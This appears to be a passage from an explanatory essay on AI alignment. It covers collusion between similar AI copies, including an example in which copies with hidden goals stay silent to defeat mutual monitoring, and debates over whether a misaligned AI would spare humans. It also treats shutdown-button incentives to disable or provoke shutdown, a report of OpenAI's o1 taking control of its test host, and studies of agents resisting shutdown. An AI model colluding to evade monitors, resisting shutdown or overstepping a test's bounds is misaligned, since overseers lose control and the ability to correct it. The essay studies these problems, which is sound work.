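One game in the study of similarity scores shows how cooperation between AIs can harm people outside the game. Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise both must sell at the lower price, and the seller who chose it takes 2 points' worth of business from the other. Undercutting drives the price down to 2, but sellers who cooperate can keep it at 5. Gemini usually cooperated at high similarity scores, as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. So did DeepSeek, except at 100 per cent. Cooperation benefits the sellers, but in a real market their customers would pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties.

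The same danger arises when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with each other without interacting directly, which could make them harder to use as monitors of their own copies.

Suppose that two copies write software for a company and check each other's work. Both have a hidden goal that leads them to insert flaws. A copy that reports the other gains 1 point towards its goal because the company trusts it more, and a copy that is reported loses 4. If both report, each ends up with −3. If both stay silent, each gets 0. Let *d* be the amount by which one copy's silence raises the probability that the other stays silent too. Silence is the better choice when

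4*d* > 1

or when *d* is greater than 0.25. Two CDT copies treat *d* as zero, so both report and the company finds the flaws. Two EDT or FDT copies that expect to choose alike stay silent. They need not exchange any message, so the company has nothing to intercept. The decision theory that gets copies out of the prisoner's dilemma makes them worse monitors here.

The company could bring in a monitor from another developer. This should weaken the link, but might not weaken it enough, because models from different companies often judged each other similar enough to cooperate. The company could also tell the monitor how different the two models are, since that wording stopped some models from cooperating, but such a trick may stop working once models have read about it.

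The collusion also depends on the hidden goal. If both copies wanted the company to find the flaws, each would report the other under CDT, EDT or FDT, and a close link between their choices would only make each more confident that the other was reporting too.

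## Agents that care about people or accept correction

A superintelligence that cared about people would usually have reason to treat them well whichever decision theory it followed. Even very slight concern might be enough, because a paperclip maximiser that had it could use nearly all its resources for paperclips and still give up a planet to keep humans alive. That would make it benign in the weak sense without any copies, predictors or trade with other worlds.

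### Could a trained AI be slightly kind?

Christiano thinks this is quite plausible. In an online exchange with Soares, he defined kindness as caring about whether existing weak agents get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to them. He thinks humans would devote much more than a millionth. Soares seemed to him about 90 per cent confident that a misaligned AI would devote less than a trillionth, and Christiano saw no good reason for such confidence.

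Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, are at least slightly kind, although nobody designed them to be. He thinks this is better evidence about AIs than the human love of art is. People would ask whether AIs will love art only because humans love it, but any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind. Christiano adds that a trained mind probably has many preferences, and each is another chance for a little kindness to appear. Training would hardly penalise a preference that affects a trillionth of an agent's use of resources. AI systems also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and earn rewards for pleasing them.

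Soares had already explained his doubts in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped people's ancestors win allies, but a reputation for honesty would have won them too. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and what counts as cheating. Soares finds it plausible that people use the same mental machinery to model themselves and one another, which would explain why imagining somebody else's pain is painful. An AI with a different kind of mind might predict the pain accurately and feel nothing. Even an AI that started out kind might change once it began to resolve conflicts among its own preferences. For example, if it were kind only when it could see a smiling person on camera, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it altogether.

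Yudkowsky has listed about ten peculiarities of human minds and history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favours, and thinks AIs will almost certainly not follow a similar path. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if so many separate things can make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of their own. The one counterargument he found compelling is that evolution shaped humans before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. That training could remove an AI's kindness, but only if kindness lowered its score. The kindness of a single species is weak evidence, but it counts against being nearly certain that AIs will have no kindness at all.

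The two also disagree about whether a slightly kind AI would be good for people. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might likewise remake people into something it preferred, or grant their wishes before they were wise enough to choose well. Christiano replies that most people who tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated the help would try something else. The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

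### What a tiny weight would buy

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that did not care about people at all would have several reasons to kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, enclose the Sun to collect its light, and make sure nobody built a rival. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply when cars arrived and which survive mostly because some people like them.

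A powerful AI would give up very little by sparing people, but that alone is no reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to let that light through to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

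If the AI had a reason to keep people alive, it would matter that doing so takes few resources. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also thinks that keeping people alive would probably use well under a billionth, mainly by slowing the AI's expansion.

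Suppose the AI values a reachable universe full of paperclips at 1, and the survival of people on an intact Earth at *w*. If keeping the Earth intact uses a share *c* of its resources, it does so when

*w* > *c*

By Ord's figures, the reachable universe contains about 15 billion galaxies, so if *c* is a billionth, the AI must care more about humanity than about 15 galaxies full of paperclips. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a slight preference for keeping people alive would be far too weak. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by caring he means being willing to give up a small fraction of whatever one has. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

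The AI may also find a way to satisfy the same preference with fewer resources. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads (computer emulations of them). He guesses that uploads might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Suppose that shelters use a tenth of a billionth and an intact Earth uses a billionth, and that the AI's preference gives an intact Earth a score of 1, shelters 0.95 and uploads 0.9. The AI picks the option with the highest value of *w* × score − fraction of resources used.

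| Weight on people (*w*) | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| below about 1 trillionth | lets everyone die |
| 1 trillionth to 2 billionths | runs people as uploads |
| 2 billionths to 18 billionths | keeps people in shelters |
| above 18 billionths | leaves the Earth intact |

Leaving the Earth intact takes a billionth of the AI's resources here, but the AI will do so only if the weight it gives to people is at least 18 times that fraction, because the alternative is shelters rather than extinction. The difference between an intact Earth and shelters also matters to people. Greenblatt counts uploading someone who would not accept it on reflection as killing them.

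No weight is large enough if an easily made substitute satisfies the AI's preference better than real people do. For example, an AI that likes having human-like beings that approve of it could build some that approve constantly. A larger *w* would only give it more reason to build them. Soares expects an AI with a slight concern for something like humans to do this kind of thing.

A slight concern for people also fails to protect them when the AI is in a hurry. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent a month, a month's delay loses it ten million times as much as the billionth above. AIs racing each other for territory may be unwilling to wait at all, and an AI that has not yet won may kill people to improve its chances. Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85 per cent chance that a misaligned AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, partly because others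 might offer it something in return. He still expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. One reader of his notes put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

### Four conditions for an aligned AI

An aligned AI would want what people would want on reflection, so it would not look for substitutes of this kind. But good results also depend on sound beliefs, a decision theory that rivals cannot exploit, and goals that survive when the AI changes itself, and any one of these can fail even if everything else is in order.

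The goals are the hardest part to specify. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine designers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and the AI starts learning whether opiates or stimulants work better. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that the problem gets worse when the AI has options that its makers could not have thought of. He imagines humans who serve ants and take satisfaction in killing anteaters. These humans end up farming anteaters and releasing them next to ant colonies in order to spear them. If the humans may only do things that ants would recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from its nest but cannot use a fungicide, and the colonies die. In another version, a council of humans cannot agree on what ants would want if they understood physics.

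An AI with good goals can still do harm if it has false beliefs. If it wants everyone to be healthy and is sure that a poison is a vaccine, it will put the poison in the water supply. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) explains why it is also risky to give an AI a false belief on purpose. Suppose designers worry that an AI will replace humans with artificial beings that need fewer resources to be happy, so they train it to believe that a group of humans is worth more than any number of such beings. The AI looks for an explanation and concludes that human DNA must be what matters. It then replaces everyone with a vast number of creatures that have human DNA and no feelings.

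An AI with good goals and sound beliefs could still follow causal decision theory and pay blackmailers who threatened a hospital. An AI that passed all these tests today might also fail them after rewriting itself. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 rewrites is about 37 per cent.

Sound beliefs, a robust decision theory and stable goals help an agent get whatever it wants, so they would make a paperclip maximiser more dangerous. Designers who are unsure whether they gave an AI the right goals therefore have reason to want an AI that lets them fix their mistakes.

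### Why a maximiser resists shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. Most expected-utility maximisers have reason not to be corrigible. The AI that drugs people to satisfy them expects people to be less satisfied if its makers stop it, so it tries to keep running, even if it understands that its makers meant something else.

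To study the problem in its simplest form, Soares and colleagues imagine an AI with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

- the AI shuts down when somebody presses the button
- it has no reason to prevent a press
- it has no reason to cause one
- it builds only successors that also obey the button
- it otherwise does its normal job

An obvious design gives the AI its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward *r* for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI may try to keep the button from being pressed if *r* is too low, and to get it pressed if *r* is too high.

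Suppose that the AI's work is worth 10, and that its makers will press the button with a probability of 0.4 if it leaves them alone. At a cost of *k*, it can disable the button. At the same cost, it can alarm its makers so much that they press the button with a probability of 0.9. Its options are worth:

- leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × *r*
- disable it: 10 − *k*
- provoke a press: 0.1 × (10 − *k*) + 0.9 × *r*

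The AI disables the button if *r* is less than 10 − 2.5*k*, and provokes a press if *r* is more than 10 + 0.2*k*.

| Cost of tampering (*k*) | Disables the button if *r* is below | Provokes a press if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.75 | 10.02 |
| 0.01 | 9.975 | 10.002 |

As tampering gets easier, the safe range of rewards shrinks towards exactly 10. A more capable AI can probably tamper more easily, so its makers would have to match the reward almost perfectly to the value it expects from its work. If they set the reward too high, the AI might do deliberate harm to make them press the button. Even a perfect match would only make the AI indifferent to whether they press it, so it would have no reason to repair a broken button or put a working one in its successors.

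Penalties for deception do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues argue that an AI that still wants to mislead its makers will search for methods the penalties do not cover. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

Another approach is to make the AI unsure of what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a game in which an AI that wants to satisfy human preferences can defer to a person about shutdown, block the shutdown, or cause it. To see why it might defer, suppose the AI thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops the plan only if it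 is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than going ahead if *e* is below about 0.46.

But the AI loses this reason to defer once it is sure it knows what people want. In the drug example, Soares and colleagues suppose the AI is uncertain about what satisfies people and learns from evidence. It still resists shutdown, because its makers told it to learn the wrong thing.

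It is also open to dispute whether most capable AIs would resist correction. Turner and colleagues have shown mathematically that agents with most possible goals tend to avoid shutdown. For example, if shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on keeps three others available, three quarters of the possible rankings of those four outcomes put one of the three first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections. An agent that avoids shutdown will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Feasible technical fixes might remove the danger. And a result about what an agent would do if somebody rearranged its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. The last objection is a good one against predictions about a particular AI, because developers do not choose goals at random, but it doesn't help with an AI that does want to keep running.

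### Preferences that leave out the time of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines several assumptions behind his theorems about shutdown. These include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its last choice, and cares about the results of tampering with its shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will tamper with the button whenever it prefers the likely results, and many agents would expect to achieve more if they kept running.

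Thornley's theorems also assume that the agent has complete preferences. Given any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, a small bonus is enough to break the tie. People often seem to lack such preferences. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician might still be torn if the law firm offered her an extra $100. If so, she prefers neither career but isn't indifferent between them. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training AIs to lack a preference in this way between any two futures in which they run for different lengths of time.

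In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The AI can prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour, but it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a year. He proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

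Suppose that an AI in a factory can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some effort on blocking it.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if it keeps running | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| Block the button | 4 | 9 | 10% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 if it blocks the button, so it chooses to block. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities in the last column and gives each length a fixed weight. With equal weights, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and blocking it is worth 6.5, so the agent leaves it alone. Any other weights lead to the same choice, because blocking the button means one fewer paperclip at either length.

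The agent still does its job, because it wants as many paperclips as possible however long it runs, but it will not protect the button. It would cut the button's wire if it could use the metal to make 6 paperclips in the short run or 11 in the long run. The design therefore works only when tampering with the button uses up something the agent wants.

John Wentworth and David Lorell object that agents with incomplete preferences can end up with less than they could have had. Suppose an agent prefers a lawyer's job with a bonus to the same job without one, and has no preference between either of these and a musician's job. It might swap the lawyer's job with the bonus for the musician's job, then swap that for the lawyer's job without the bonus. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to show that such agents need not make this mistake. For example, an agent could remember what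 it has given up and refuse anything worse. It would then turn down the second swap, although it might have accepted it if it had started as a musician.

It is harder to say whether anyone can train a powerful AI to have these preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments with simple agents that move around small grids. In training, an agent gets less reward for repeating a run of the same length, so it does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can each time. The agents learned to do both. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The Shutdown Problem* doubted that anyone could instil such preferences in practice, and guessed, without much confidence, that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple an AI.

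### Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

Thornley's proposal gives up the assumption that a capable AI has a complete ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that expected-utility maximisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It isn't necessary, because a system's preferences can be coherent for a particular task without fitting into one scale for everything. A translation program, for example, could rank translations without ranking possible futures of the galaxy. Nor is it sufficient, because the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would rather align each AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

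Barrington proposes absolute duties instead. His AI first compares its options by how far they respect its duties, and considers other values only to break ties. It could have duties to obey the shutdown button and not to interfere with it. Its designers wouldn't have to balance the rewards for running and shutting down, because the AI could strongly prefer to keep running and still stop. But it would have a motive to look for loopholes, so they would have to define the duties very precisely. Otherwise, an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

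Almost every act carries some risk of killing somebody, so Barrington has the AI round small expected violations of duty down to zero. This leads to choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. In his example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and one chamber is loaded. If the bullet is in Chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he does not pull it. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie would not pull the trigger if he knew where the bullet was. But he does not know, so the 1 per cent risk of killing Amber may round down to zero, and he then pulls the trigger for the chance of saving many people. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse to pull the trigger wherever it knew the bullet to be, it would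 also refuse when it did not know. Barrington argues that AIs with absolute duties would still not behave irrationally, and would face no pressure from their environment to become maximisers.

Yudkowsky expects such pressure. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that an AI content with modest results might build a maximiser to get them, since doing so would also satisfy it. He also thinks companies train AIs to be persistent because persistent AIs solve harder problems. For example, in a test of its hacking skills, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. It found a way to control the computer hosting the test, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer.

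This shows that training can make a model very persistent at a task, but a persistent model need not have a complete ranking of outcomes or any goal of controlling the Sun. Yudkowsky's point about successors is harder to answer. A limited AI that can build other AIs stays safe only if its limits also apply to what it builds, which is why Soares and colleagues included successors in their requirements.

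### Training values into language models

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on AI agents in use. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents at work into tests of whether they stop when told to. The researchers insert a shutdown request partway through a task, and the agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to halt or carry on. They also analyse the reasons agents give for carrying on, one of which is that the task should come first. An agent can therefore resist shutdown simply because it wants to finish its work. Finally, the researchers examine how easily agents can recognise the tests, since an agent that recognises one might stop only because it thinks somebody is watching.

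*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on how to teach a model good values that it will apply in new situations. The researchers trained an older version of Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants the model to act and why.

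When the researchers instead trained a model on cases that resembled the test, it scored better on the test but no better in separate audits. So a good score can mean that a model has learned little beyond how to behave in one kind of situation. The advice and the documents may have worked better because they gave the model reasons it could apply in other situations.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), however, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior in only a narrow range of contexts. This is a serious problem for training a superintelligence to care about people or accept correction, because its makers cannot safely train or test it in a situation where it has enough power to ignore them.
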